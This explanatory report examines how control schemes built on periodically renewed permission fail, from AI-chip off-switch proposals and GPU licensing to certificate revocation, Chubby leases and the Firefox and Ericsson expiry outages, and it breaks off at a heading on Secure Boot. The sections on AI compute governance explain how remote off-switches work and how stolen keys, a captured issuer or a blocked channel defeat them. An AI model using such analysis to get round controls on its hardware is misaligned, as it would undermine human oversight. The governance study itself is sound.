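# Failure modes of control schemes that require periodic renewed permission

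## Permission that lapses unless renewed, and how its issuer can fail

Some machines, programs and AI agents work only while someone outside them keeps renewing their permission. Software firms use this arrangement to make sure customers pay, certificate authorities use it to limit the damage from a stolen key, railways use it to stop a train whose driver has collapsed, and some researchers now propose it for the chips that train AI models. The party that renews the permission can go offline, go out of business, have its keys stolen or fall under the control of people with other aims.

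A graphics processor in a data centre could be required to fetch a signed licence from a server once a day. NVIDIA, the American chip maker, sells something close to this for customers who share a processor among several virtual machines (simulated computers running on one real one). According to NVIDIA's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, the virtual machine contacts a licence server when it starts and borrows a licence, which lasts one day by default but can be set by an administrator to last from ten minutes to seven days. Once running, it can go up to a day without reaching the server. A virtual machine that starts without obtaining a licence runs at full speed for 20 minutes. The driver then caps the display at 15 frames per second and slows any program that uses CUDA, NVIDIA's software for general computation on its chips. After 24 hours, the cap drops to three frames per second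 and CUDA stops working.

The server here is the *issuer*, the person, firm, state or server that grants and renews permission. The virtual machine is the *holder*, the device, program or agent that needs permission to keep working. A *licence* is a signed message that lets a holder run for a set time or a set amount of work (NVIDIA's guide does not specify a signature, but the imagined device needs one). Its *validity period* is how long one grant lasts, in this case a day. A *grace period* is extra time in which a holder may keep running, fully or partly, after its permission has lapsed. NVIDIA's 20 minutes at full speed serve the same purpose for a machine that has just started. The machine then enters a *reduced mode*, a limited set of functions that stays available without permission. A holder *fails closed* if it stops when it cannot confirm its permission, and *fails open* if it carries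 on. NVIDIA's product fails open for 20 minutes and then fails closed in stages. When the validity period is very short, engineers usually speak of a *heartbeat*, a frequently repeated signal whose absence counts as a withdrawal of permission.

An issuer may itself need renewed permission from someone else. Customers who don't want to depend on NVIDIA's cloud can run the licence server on their own premises. But NVIDIA's guide for administrators says that, since version 3.4 of the server software, the file that authorises such a server expires three years after download, so these customers still have to go back to NVIDIA every three years.

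### Digital signatures

Digital signatures let the holder of a licence recognise forgeries, which would otherwise make the licence useless. The issuer generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It computes a third number, the signature, from the private key and a message. Anybody who has the message, the signature and the public key can run a check that succeeds only if the private key produced that signature for exactly that message. The holder needs no secret of its own, because nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from a well-chosen public key on existing computers. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that keeps the issuer's public key in memory nobody can rewrite and uses it to tell authentic licences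 from counterfeits.

A copied licence still has a valid signature, so a chip would keep accepting it unless the licence contained something else to prevent reuse. O'Gara and colleagues add a serial number, which must rise with each new licence, and a device number, so that one chip's licence doesn't work on another. An expiry date also limits reuse. But the signature check can't show who now holds the private key or why they signed, so a licence signed with a stolen key passes too.

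### Stop orders and lapsing permission

The obvious alternative to lapsing permission is a *stop order*, an active command to halt. The holder runs until the order arrives, even if the issuer goes silent for a month. Delivery is difficult because the person who most wants the holder to keep running often controls the communication channel. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chooses lapsing permission for AI chips because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to shielded, unconnected chips in unknown places. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call expiring licences the only reliable remote off-switch, since the owner decides what information reaches the device.

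When permission lapses unless renewed, whoever wants a system to keep running has to get the renewal to it. An owner can disconnect a chip to block a stop order and keep using it, but an owner who disconnects a chip with an expiring licence soon loses the use of it. The licence doesn't have to arrive over a network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that it can reach an unconnected chip on a physical drive. People who want to keep a hidden machine running will carry a licence to it, but they won't carry a stop order.

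The web has tried both methods. A web certificate is a signed statement that ties a site's name to its public key, and browsers check it before they trust a connection. If somebody steals the site's private key, the firm that issued the certificate can revoke it, or cancel it before it expires. A browser learns of the revocation by asking the issuer's server. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a blog post by an engineer who worked on Google's Chrome browser, discusses what the browser should do when it can't get an answer. In practice, browsers failed open, meaning they accepted the certificate anyway. One reason was that connections are unreliable. Another was that hotel networks often block the lookup until the guest has logged in, on a page that itself needs a certificate. And if every browser failed closed, refusing to connect without an answer, an attacker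 could make many websites unreachable by knocking out one issuer's server.

Failing open ruins the check, because an attacker can exploit a stolen key only where he can intercept the victim's traffic, and from there he can usually block the revocation lookup too. ImperialViolet (2012) compared such checks to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". According to the blog agwa.name, Chrome users noticed nothing when Google's own revocation server went down, because Chrome never queries it. Edge, Safari and Firefox do send the query, but they allow the connection if they don't get a proper response.

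Certificate issuers have since moved towards relying on expiry. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, now offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, says they were introduced partly because revocation is unreliable, and Let's Encrypt's *We Issued Our First Six Day Cert* announced that they would carry no address for revocation checks. Industry rules do not require certificates valid for less than seven days to be revocable, according to acmeprotocol.dev's *Certificate Lifetime*. The short certificates are optional, and as of July 2026 the vast majority of certificates Let's Encrypt issued still lasted 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

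### Four ways an issuer can fail

This kind of scheme fails if a holder stops when a properly working issuer would have renewed its permission, or runs when such an issuer would have refused.

An issuer that is *offline*, perhaps because its server has crashed or someone has flooded it with junk traffic, cannot renew permission. Holders that fail closed all stop when their current permission runs out, including those the issuer meant to refuse, so an outage alone makes some stop wrongly but none run wrongly. Holders that fail open all keep running, so none stop wrongly, but any that the issuer meant to refuse run wrongly until it comes back. The usual remedy is spare capacity. NVIDIA supports clusters of up to nine licence servers, and warns customers who run only two that after one fails the other becomes "a single point of failure".

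An issuer can also be *gone for good*, because the firm has closed, the agency no longer exists or the keys are lost. At first this looks like an outage. Holders that fail closed stop when they shouldn't and never start again. Petrie lists the destruction of all signing keys as an attack that would permanently disable every chip, and recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Holders that fail open run indefinitely, including ones that should have been stopped, and no one can refuse them permission any more.

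*Stolen keys* mostly cause holders to run wrongly, because the thief can sign any number of licences for anyone. The theft by itself doesn't stop any holders, since the real issuer still has the key and can keep signing. But once the issuer discovers the theft, it has to make holders reject the old key, and any honest holder that has not yet received a licence under the new key stops wrongly. If holders also obey stop orders signed with the stolen key, the thief can halt them directly.

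*Capture* is control of a working issuer by a party that uses it for ends its holders did not accept. The server still answers and the signatures are genuine, but a new owner, a government or an insider decides who gets them. The captor can make both errors at once and choose whom they affect, refusing some holders in good standing and licensing others that the old issuer would have turned down. It can also refuse without saying so. Writing about chips that must confirm their location with a trusted server, Petrie and colleagues observe that the server's operator could shut down a particular chip by not answering it. Capture is also the failure that technical designs most easily leave out. Petrie's table of threats to the issuer covers network disruption, destroyed keys and stolen keys, but who authorises, and how, is outside the paper's scope.

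### What the time limits buy

Three quantities determine how long a refused holder keeps running and how long an outage can last before it does harm: the validity period *L*, the interval between renewals *R*, and the grace period *G*. Each renewal gives the holder a new licence of length *L*. If a renewal fails, the holder keeps trying, and it stops if no attempt has succeeded by the end of the grace period.

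After the issuer decides to refuse a holder, the holder can keep running for at most *L* + *G*. This maximum applies when the issuer decides just after a renewal, because the holder still has the full validity period, *L*, followed by the grace period, *G*.

If the issuer goes offline, the holder that was just about to renew has the least time left. Its licence is already *R* old, so it has *L* − *R* left, plus the grace period *G*. An outage shorter than *L* − *R* + *G* therefore stops nobody.

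Take a licence that lasts seven days, with daily renewal and no grace period: *L* = 7, *R* = 1, *G* = 0. A refusal takes up to 7 + 0 = 7 days to bite, and any outage shorter than 7 − 1 + 0 = 6 days is harmless. After that, holders start to stop in the order in which they last renewed. If renewals fall evenly through the day, the share of the fleet that is down after *t* days of outage, for *t* between *L* − *R* + *G* and *L* + *G*, is

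(*t* − (*L* − *R* + *G*)) / *R*

which gives one half at day 6.5 and the whole fleet at day 7. The operator sees six days in which nothing happens and then loses everything in one.

The same sums work for web certificates. Ivan Ristić writes a newsletter on cryptography for the training firm Feisty Duck, and Ristić (2026), in *Let's Encrypt's Six-Day Certificates Generally Available*, compares 90-day certificates that the site renews every 60 days with six-day certificates that it renews after about four. An earlier issue, Feisty Duck's *Short-Lived Certificates Are Coming in 2025*, suggested that daily renewal would be prudent for the short ones. Without a grace period, and counting the six-day certificate at its actual 160 hours:

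| Scheme | *L* (days) | *R* (days) | Longest run after refusal (days) | Harmless outage (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 7 | 1 | 7 | up to 6 |
| 90-day certificate | 90 | 60 | 90 | up to 30 |
| Six-day certificate, renewed after four days | 6.7 | 4 | 6.7 | up to 2.7 |
| Six-day certificate, renewed daily | 6.7 | 1 | 6.7 | up to 5.7 |

Ristić points out that a site that checks its certificates daily gets about thirty chances to renew a 90-day certificate but only about three to renew a six-day one, so six-day certificates require somebody to work weekends. Renewing more often helps, because a smaller *R* lengthens the harmless outage without changing the stopping delay. But it also makes more work for the issuer, which has to issue fifteen times as many certificates at four-day intervals, by Ristić's count, and sixty times as many at daily intervals, by Feisty Duck's.

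An issuer failure lasting more than a few days also does more harm when validity periods are short. In *New SSL/TLS certs to each live no longer than 47 days*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, Borg (2025) objects that six-day certificates make Let's Encrypt "a very scary single point of failure". Borg argues that if an issuer collapsed or fell into hostile hands, customers with 90-day certificates would have a few weeks to move to another issuer, which might not be enough, while those with six-day certificates would have only days.

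*L* and *G* appear in both formulas only as a sum, so a grace period at full function has the same effect as a longer licence. A grace period in reduced mode, however, lessens the harm from both errors, because a holder stopped wrongly keeps some use of the machine and a refused holder can do less with it. How much function to leave is a matter of judgement, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes one proposal, from the research organisation RAND, in which a chip falls back to 1% of its performance. Reduced mode works best when the functions an honest holder needs most are not the ones a refused holder would abuse, and it helps very little when they are the same.

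The formulas also apply only if the holder keeps its licence through the outage, and a restart can remove it. NVIDIA's virtual machines return their licences when they shut down and need the server again when they start, so restarting during an outage cuts the time left at full speed from as much as a day to 20 minutes. In Petrie's chip design, the allowance resets to zero at every power-on. A power cut that disables the licence server and restarts the holders could leave them with no tolerance for the outage.

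If the issuer might need a month to recover, and a refused holder could do intolerable harm in a week, no choice of *L*, *R* and *G* will satisfy both requirements.

### Why silence is ambiguous

That conflict would arise with other formulas too, because the holder receives nothing whether the issuer is withholding renewal to refuse permission or has broken down, so it must respond the same way in both cases. If it can keep running through an outage of up to six days, it can also keep running for up to six days after a refusal. Outage tolerance can therefore never exceed stopping delay, however the timer is designed.

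Computer scientists met this problem long ago in failure detectors, programs that monitor other programs and report which have crashed. *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors* (2022) calls it impossible to distinguish a failed process from a slow one, so designers can only choose which mistake to risk. *Robust Failure Detection Architecture for Large Scale Distributed Systems* (2009) explains that a short timeout catches crashes quickly but often flags healthy programs that are slow to respond, while a long one raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to catch real crashes. A holder waiting for permission has a harder problem, because the issuer may have deliberately refused, or somebody may have staged what looks like an accident.

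One might object that the issuer could simply answer. Let it reply to every request with either a signed licence or a signed refusal. The holder stops at once if it receives a refusal, and if it receives nothing it waits, say, a month. On an honest network this really does beat the limit: a refused holder stops at its next request, within *R*, while an outage of several weeks does no harm. NVIDIA's software already records the difference. Its log has one message for failed communication with the server and another for a server that replies that it has too few licences left. (The guide gives a single slowdown schedule all the same, whatever the reason a machine has no licence.)

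Anyone who controls the line can drop the refusal without forging anything or stealing a key. The holder then receives nothing and waits out its month, so against that attacker the stopping delay is a month and the limit applies again. An attacker can also reuse old messages. A signed statement that a certificate is still good remains valid for some days, and ImperialViolet says an attacker can save one from before the revocation and present it afterwards. The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, describes a similar "indefinite freeze attack", in which the attacker keeps answering with the same outdated data. An early copy of the specification says that someone in that position can always block updates, and The Update Framework has the narrower goal of making sure the failure is noticed. An expiry date lets the holder detect that it has had no fresh message, but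 the holder must still act on that.

Signed refusals are still useful when nobody who can intercept them wants to block them. For example, an owner whose machine has been hacked would want it stopped quickly. They also help when blocking them takes extra effort. ImperialViolet's example is a malicious program emailed to a victim under a revoked signature. The sender can reach the victim's inbox but usually can't intercept the victim's network traffic, so the revocation check gets through. A scheme can therefore use refusals to stop a machine quickly and rely on lapse if they don't arrive, with *L* + *G* as the worst case.

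The drawback is that a signed refusal works as a stop order, so anyone who captures the issuer or steals its key could use one to halt every connected holder within the hour. If a captor can only withhold renewals, the first holder doesn't stop until *L* − *R* + *G* has passed. In the worked example, this delay gives holders six days to protest or find another issuer, if they notice that renewals have stopped.

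An issuer that is down also cannot sign a statement that it is down. A second server could confirm the outage, and holders could treat that confirmation as permission to continue. But the second server would then be an issuer too, and could fail in the same four ways.

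## Google's Chubby: a lease service built to survive its own outages

Inside a data centre, one company usually owns both the issuer and the holders, and nobody is trying to block the messages between them. A holder still can't tell why an issuer has gone silent, and engineers have worked on this problem since the 1980s. Their main tool is the *lease*, a right that one machine grants another for a fixed term and that expires automatically.

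*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes a way for workstations to keep local copies of files without reading out-of-date ones. The server issues each copy with a promise that nobody will change the original without the workstation's consent for a set period, such as ten seconds. During that period, the workstation can read its copy without checking with the server. When somebody wants to install a new version, the server asks every leaseholder to agree. If one has crashed or can't be reached, the server waits until that lease runs out and then goes ahead. If leases never expired, the server would have to either wait indefinitely or change the file without the workstation's consent. The later version of the Andrew file system did the latter, and a workstation that had lost contact could go on using a stale copy for up to ten minutes.

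The ten-second term was a trade-off between traffic and delay. With a term of zero, workstations must check with the server at every read, and in a recording of real file use, these checks made up 30% of the server's traffic. A ten-second term cut the checks to a tenth, leaving total traffic only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. A longer term would save little more traffic, and would lengthen both the wait after a workstation crashed and the server's recovery. A restarted server has lost its record of leases but must still honour them, and the easiest way is to block all changes for as long as the longest lease it ever granted.

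### Why leases depend on clocks

The server and the workstation can each time a lease, so neither needs a message when it ends. But if the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, the server may allow a change while the workstation is still using its copy. The opposite errors only make the workstation stop using its copy early and send another request. Gray and Cheriton require only that the clocks' speeds differ by no more than a known amount. The clocks can show different times of day, since the server can send the lease term as a duration.

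Trencséni (2026), in *PaxosLease Revisited*, gives the exact margin. Suppose every clock runs within a fraction *ρ* of the true rate, and the holder stops after a time *H* on its own clock. The issuer must then wait at least

*W* = *H* × (1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

on its own clock before it grants the right to anyone else. With a ten-second lease and clocks that may be 1% out, that is 10.2 seconds. *Bodega* (2025) describes a version with a fixed allowance on each side, in which the holder stops slightly early and the issuer waits slightly longer than the term.

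Such a margin does not protect against a clock that jumps. In a blog post on distributed locks, Kleppmann (2016) describes this failure in a scheme where a client owns a lock if it holds it on three of five servers. Client 1 gets the lock on servers A, B and C. The clock on C then jumps forward, so the lock expires early there and C grants it to client 2, which also gets it from D and E. Each client has now been granted the lock by three servers and treats itself as the owner.

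Programmers often get leases wrong even with good clocks. Trencséni checked a lease protocol published in 2012 with software that searches through possible sequences of events, and found some that gave two owners the same lease. Many databases use Raft, which lets a group of servers elect a leader and keep identical records. According to *LeaseGuard* (Davis, Demirbas and Deng, 2025), most Raft systems either implement leases incorrectly or don't use them. Bugs that users reported in HashiCorp's version of Raft in 2016 and in etcd's in 2024 were still open when the paper was written. Even correct leases can interrupt service, because a new leader must wait for the previous leader's lease to expire. In the database TiDB, this wait causes ten seconds of unavailability after an election.

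### A Chubby session, step by step

Chubby is a service that Google's programs use to agree on which of several servers is in charge. The candidates all try to take the same lock, and the one that succeeds becomes the leader, often for hours or days. A Chubby installation, or *cell*, usually has five servers, which elect one of themselves *master* (Burrows, 2006, *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*). The cell works as long as three of the five are running. In this report's terms, the master is the issuer, each client program is a holder, and the permission is a *session*. While its session is valid, a client keeps its locks and its local copies of Chubby's files.

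A session lease lasts 12 seconds by default. The client sends a renewal message, called a KeepAlive, and the master holds it until the current lease has nearly run out. The master then replies with a new expiry time, and the client immediately sends another KeepAlive. This exchange happens about every seven seconds. The client also keeps its own, slightly early estimate of when the lease ends, to allow for the reply's time in transit and the possibility that the master's clock runs faster than the client's.

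If that estimate runs out before a reply comes, the client can't tell whether the master has ended the session, a state Burrows calls *jeopardy*. The Chubby library inside the client program empties its local copies and holds up any further calls to Chubby. It can also warn the rest of the program, which can then pause its own work. The client keeps looking for a master during a grace period of 45 seconds. If it finds one that still recognises the session, the library reports that the session is safe and work resumes. Otherwise the client treats the session as expired and loses its locks.

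Jeopardy is a reduced mode in which the client neither relies on its permission nor gives it up. This suits both possible causes of the master's silence. If the master has died, no one can give the client's locks away, because only a master can do that. The countdown on every session therefore stops until the next master takes over, and a client that waits loses only time. If the master is alive but the client has been cut off, the master will end the session and may let another program take the lock. Waiting then achieves nothing, but it does no harm provided the client has actually paused.

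The table shows one failover with the default durations. The crash time is invented, but the 14 seconds until a new master takes over match a failover Burrows recorded in a typical cell.

| Seconds since the last renewal | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The master renews the client's lease until second 12. |
| 5 | The master crashes while holding the client's next KeepAlive. |
| 12 | The lease ends by the client's estimate. Jeopardy and the 45-second grace period begin. |
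| 19 | A new master takes over. It assumes that every session has the longest lease its predecessor could have granted. |
| Just after 19 | The new master rejects the client's first message, which carries the old master's number. The client tries again, succeeds and leaves jeopardy. |
| 57 | The grace period would have ended here, and the client would have lost its session. |

The program in this example is delayed by about seven seconds. By the earlier formula, with *L* = 12, *R* = 7 and *G* = 45, sessions should survive any outage shorter than about 50 seconds. Most outages in practice were shorter than that. Burrows counted 61 in 700 cell-days of records, excluding maintenance that shut down a whole data centre, and 52 of them lasted less than 30 seconds. A cut-off client that heeds the warning stops relying on its permission after 12 seconds rather than 57, so the grace period also adds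 little stopping delay.

### Acting on an expired lease

The library can delay calls to Chubby but not a program's writes to other servers, and a paused program can't respond to a warning. Kleppmann describes how this corrupts data. A client takes a lock, reads a file and prepares a new version, then freezes, perhaps because its language runtime has paused it to reclaim unused memory, which has been known to take minutes. Meanwhile the lease expires, and a second client takes the lock and changes the file. When the first client resumes, it doesn't detect the delay and writes its own version over the second client's. The HBase database once had this bug.

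Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve the problem, because the client can freeze between the check and the write. The write can also arrive late because of delays outside the client. In one incident at GitHub, the network delayed messages for about 90 seconds.

The fix is to number the permissions and have the resource check the numbers. In Kleppmann's example, the first client's lock comes with the number 33 and the second client's with 34, and each client attaches its number to every write. Once the storage server has accepted a write numbered 34, it rejects any that arrives with 33, no matter how long the message was delayed or whether the client still treats its lock as valid. The server needs no clock for this because it only compares numbers.

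Chubby already offered such numbers in 2006, inside a short string called a sequencer that a client could send with its requests. Many existing servers had no code to check sequencers, so Burrows added a substitute he called imperfect. If a lock's holder fails or loses contact, Chubby prevents other clients from taking the lock for up to a minute, to give any late messages from the old holder time to arrive first.

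Amazon's cloud division had a failure of the same kind in October 2025, in a system that used numbered plans to update internet addresses. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), a program checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, but only when it started work. It was then unusually delayed. Meanwhile, a second program applied a much newer plan to the main address of DynamoDB, a database on which many other Amazon services depend. The first program then overwrote the newer plan with its own. The second program deleted that older plan as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. Comparing plan numbers at each write would probably have prevented this.

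### When every lease lapses at once

The same outage shows what can happen after an issuer comes back. Amazon rents out virtual machines that run on its physical servers. A management system keeps a lease on each server, with a check every few minutes that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, from 11:48 p.m. to 2:25 a.m., the leases gradually timed out. Virtual machines already running carried on, because the leases governed only changes such as new launches, but Amazon couldn't place a new virtual machine on a server without a lease.

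When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. It had so many to renew that attempts timed out, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and every server had a lease again at 5:28 a.m. DynamoDB had been down for a little over two and a half hours, and restoring the leases took another three.

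When Chubby's master is overloaded, it can reduce the load by lengthening leases from 12 seconds to about 60. Renewals made up 93% of the requests in the cell that Burrows sampled, so longer leases remove most of the load. However, they also slow the response when a client fails.

### Taking the service down on purpose

These safeguards protect only programs written to cope with an outage, and Burrows found that Google's developers tended to assume Chubby would always be available. One team built a system in which hundreds of machines began recovery work lasting tens of minutes every time Chubby elected a new master. Chubby also notified programs of each failover so that they could check for missed changes, but many developers wrote their programs to crash when notified.

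The trouble was worst with the *global* cell, whose five servers are spread around the world. It rarely failed, because three distant data centres would have to go down together. Teams came to build services that could not work without it, and when it did fail, users outside Google noticed. Its engineers responded by setting an availability target and making sure not to exceed it by much. If real failures in a quarter haven't used up the permitted downtime, they switch the global cell off themselves. Teams that have come to depend on it therefore find out soon after the change that caused the dependence. *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book on running large systems, advises "Don't overachieve", because people build on the reliability they observe, whatever the published promise.

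Google can test this way because a failed web service seldom injures anyone and its engineers can end the test when they like. They argue that perfect reliability generally isn't worth its cost, but they make exceptions for pacemakers and antilock brakes. Switching off a remote server would be an unacceptable way to find out whether a pacemaker depends on it.

There is a case for deliberate outages even where some people could be hurt, if a real outage is coming anyway. *Planned Power Outages* (jefftk, 2019) argues this for electricity, after a Californian utility cut off customers who included people with refrigerated insulin and people who use breathing machines for sleep apnoea. The grid is reliable enough that such people stop preparing for a failure, but earthquakes guarantee that one will come. The post proposes a test cut whenever about a year has passed without an outage, along with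 backup power for medical equipment, paid for by insurers and issued by default. The argument depends mostly on the backup power, because a test that started before everyone had it, or that outlasted the batteries, would injure the people it was meant to protect.

Long validity periods make such tests harder to run. In the earlier example of seven-day licences, the issuer would have to withhold renewals for six days to find out which holders had no fallback, and by then those holders would actually be stopping. Withholding renewal from one holder at a time, with its operator's agreement and somebody standing by to restore it, would be safer. This would identify the holders that can't cope, but it wouldn't reveal a jam like Amazon's, which appears only when a whole fleet renews at once.

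## Expired certificates: Firefox and Ericsson stopped, Secure Boot kept running

Chubby's clients renew their leases every few seconds, so its engineers soon learn if renewal has stopped working. Certificates can last for years, and by the time one expires, whoever chose the date may have changed jobs and nobody may remember which machines check it. An issuer that overlooks a renewal is online and willing to grant it, but the holder still has to decide what to do without it. Ericsson's phone-network software and the Firefox browser failed closed when their certificates expired in 2018 and 2019, while PCs failed open when Microsoft's certificates for Secure Boot, which guards a PC's start-up, expired in 2026.

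### Certificate chains

To check a certificate, a program needs the signer's public key, and it may need a second certificate to confirm whose key that is. This chain of certificates ends at a *root certificate*, which the program trusts because the program's makers built it in.

Firefox uses such a chain for add-ons, small programs by outside developers that block advertisements or manage tabs. Since 2015 it has required Mozilla, the browser's maker, to sign every add-on, because malicious ones had become a serious problem. Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* describes the three levels. Mozilla keeps the root's private key offline in a secure hardware device and uses it every few years to sign an *intermediate certificate*, whose key stays online for daily work. For each add-on, the signing service creates a new *end certificate*, signs it with the intermediate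 key, and signs the add-on with the end certificate's key. The root key, which would be the hardest to replace, is therefore rarely exposed.

Firefox checks the chain from the bottom up. The end certificate's key must match the signature on the add-on, the intermediate's key must match the signature on the end certificate, and the root's key must match the signature on the intermediate. Certificates also carry start and end dates. A commenter at LWN (2025), a Linux news site, explains that the end date is there mainly in case someone steals a key unnoticed. If the intermediate is out of date, Firefox no longer has a valid statement of whose key signed the end certificate, so it treats the add-on as if nobody had vouched for it, even though the add-on hasn't changed and all the signatures still match. Nearly all of the more than 15,000 Firefox add-ons depended on the same intermediate certificate.

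### Firefox, May 2019

Mozilla had known its intermediate certificate's expiry date since issuing the certificate two years earlier, according to Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary*. *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report* (Saint-Andre and Miller, 2019) found that Mozilla had also generated a replacement and planned to deploy it. The old certificate expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on Saturday 4 May, early Friday evening in California.

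Add-ons stopped at different times for different users, because each copy of Firefox checks them only about once every 24 hours, on its own schedule. A successful check works like a one-day licence. In the earlier notation, *L* and *R* are both one day and *G* is zero, so *L* − *R* + *G* is zero and even a short lapse does harm. If the checks fall evenly through the day, half of the running browsers lose their add-ons within 12 hours and the rest within 24. Mooney estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of Firefox users have add-ons.

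| Time since expiry | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Add-ons begin to fail. Users complain on Twitter and Reddit, and Mozilla assembles a team. |
| About 6 hours | Mozilla sends out a hotfix that postpones the daily check. |
| Just under 9 hours | Mozilla sends out a new intermediate certificate. |
| 15 to 21 hours | Most users have the new certificate. |
| Within 48 hours | Mozilla releases repaired versions of Firefox for desktop computers and Android phones. |
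| 20 days | Mozilla releases the last fix, for users of older versions. |

The first hotfix made Firefox fail open, so browsers that had not yet re-checked their add-ons would keep them. Browsers received it through a system they contact every six hours, so the average browser would have picked it up nine hours after the expiry. By then about three-eighths of the running browsers would already have failed the check, again assuming that checks are spread evenly. If every browser had checked at the moment of expiry, the hotfix would have arrived too late for all of them.

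For the permanent repair, Mozilla's engineers made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one. The signatures on the existing end certificates matched that key, so they worked with the new certificate too. Firefox can build a chain using certificates from its own database as well as those that came with the add-on, so adding the new certificate to the database was enough to re-enable thousands of add-ons. Mozilla had ruled out signing every add-on again because the signing service wasn't built for bulk work, and users would have had to manually update any add-on they had installed from somewhere other than Mozilla.

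The engineers sent the new certificate to users through Normandy, a system Mozilla had built for running experiments on users' browsers. Normandy can deliver a special kind of add-on with wide access to Firefox's internals. The engineers used one to install the certificate and make Firefox check all add-ons again. This add-on also needed a valid signature, so Mozilla signed it using the new certificate it contained.

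Mozilla spent much of the nine hours dealing with precautions that are normally sensible. The root key was offline, so an engineer had to drive to where Mozilla stored it. The first few certificates weren't quite right, and testing each one took an hour or two. Mozilla had also switched off its signing service to avoid making the problem worse, and then had to work around that to sign the repair. The drive was necessary despite the replacement certificate generated earlier, probably because Mozilla had intended that one for signing new add-ons, whereas the repair needed a certificate for the old key.

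The repair sent through Normandy missed people who had turned off experiments or usage reporting, everyone using Firefox on Android, and some users of versions repackaged by other organisations. It also missed people behind corporate proxies that intercept encrypted traffic, because Firefox refuses to install add-ons over such connections, and people with very old copies of the browser. Most of these people had to wait for a new version of Firefox. Mozilla had tied permission for experiments to permission for data collection, so some users had to turn on data collection to get the repair. To remove the resulting data, which it did not want, Mozilla deleted a week of usage data collected from all desktop users. Some people also lost data stored by their add-ons.

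*What the teams believed.* Saint-Andre and Miller reject the explanation that Mozilla simply forgot to renew. After an earlier outage, engineers had stopped Firefox from checking the dates on end certificates. The team that ran the signing service concluded that Firefox ignored all expiry dates, so they saw no urgency. The team that wrote the checking code knew the exemption covered end certificates, but may not have realised that the security library it used still checked the dates on intermediates. The library's maintainers weren't responsible for how other teams used it. The testers didn't test for an expiring intermediate, and Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* calls the lack of any testing at future dates a fundamental oversight. Setting the clock forward on one test machine would probably have exposed the problem.

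A calendar reminder would not have helped much, since the people who knew the date thought the expiry would be harmless. Mooney's list of follow-up work includes an audit of everything with an expiry date and a plan for the replacement certificate, which was due to expire in 2025.

### Ericsson, December 2018

Firefox's daily checks spread the effects of one expiry date over 24 hours. Five months earlier, phone networks in several countries had lost service at the same time. They used software from Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, that tracks where phones are and manages their connections. Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) named an expired certificate in two versions of the software as the main cause. Ericsson had built the certificate into the program before shipping it, so it expired in every copy at the same moment, 4.30 a.m. in Britain and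 1.30 p.m. in Japan on 6 December 2018.

In Britain, the outage affected all 25 million direct customers of the operator O2, along with customers of smaller companies that use its network. It lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019) by Ofcom, the British regulator. O2 and Ericsson took about 12 hours to find a repair that worked, then restored service in phases to avoid overloading the network. 2G and 3G data were back by 9.30 p.m., and 4G was fully restored at 3.12 the next morning.

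In Japan, SoftBank's 4G service was down nationwide from 1.39 p.m. to 6.04 p.m., according to SoftBank's *Apology for Mobile Communication Service Troubles* (2018). SoftBank reported that, according to Ericsson, operators in 11 countries had failed at the same time. About 30.6 million lines lost service. Their phones fell back on the older 3G network, which became so congested that it was also hard to use. Japan's communications ministry later described shops that couldn't take payments by phone and couriers who couldn't use their phones.

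Slides that SoftBank presented to the ministry explain how an expired certificate could stop a telephone exchange. A health monitor inside each switch collected data on load and user management over an encrypted connection, which the certificate secured. When the certificate expired, the monitor could no longer get the data, and the switch treated this as a serious fault and restarted. On this account, the parts that handled calls had not failed, but the monitor was designed to treat lost contact with them as a breakdown.

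SoftBank had backup equipment in eastern and western Japan, but all of it ran the same software, containing a certificate with the same expiry date, so it all failed at once. This also made the cause hard to find. Alarms came from base stations and other equipment as well as from the switches, and engineers first suspected the transmission lines that the two centres shared. They identified the switches after two and a quarter hours. They reverted to an earlier version of the software without such a certificate, and service returned everywhere a little over two hours later.

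SoftBank had run the two versions side by side for six weeks that spring to confirm that the new one worked, then retired the old one. Six weeks was too short to reveal a fault that appears after nine months. If SoftBank had left some switches on the old version, part of its network would presumably have kept running.

Neither operator could have looked up the date. O2 did not know that the software contained an embedded certificate, and Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps and had not broken the rules. In its accident report for the year, the Japanese ministry found that even Ericsson could not view the certificate, and that only one of its subcontractors could. According to the minutes of the ministry's review meeting, 総務省's *電気通信事故検証会議（第６回）議事要旨* (2019), the certificate belonged to a function added at others' request. One reviewer said that no outside certificate authority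 had issued it, so Ericsson could have given it a very long life, and guessed that the engineer responsible hadn't thought about the date. The usual certificate format requires an expiry date, even when nobody intends to withdraw permission.

The ministry then asked operators to forbid embedded certificates in their contracts for critical software, to keep several older versions, and to test new software with the clock set forward. SoftBank also planned to add switches from a second manufacturer. The reviewers accepted using a second manufacturer as one possible remedy but warned against making it a general rule, since different makers' equipment may not work together in an emergency. One reviewer pointed out that setting the clock forward would miss a fault planted to appear on a particular day, such as Christmas, because nobody can test every date.

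### Secure Boot, 2026

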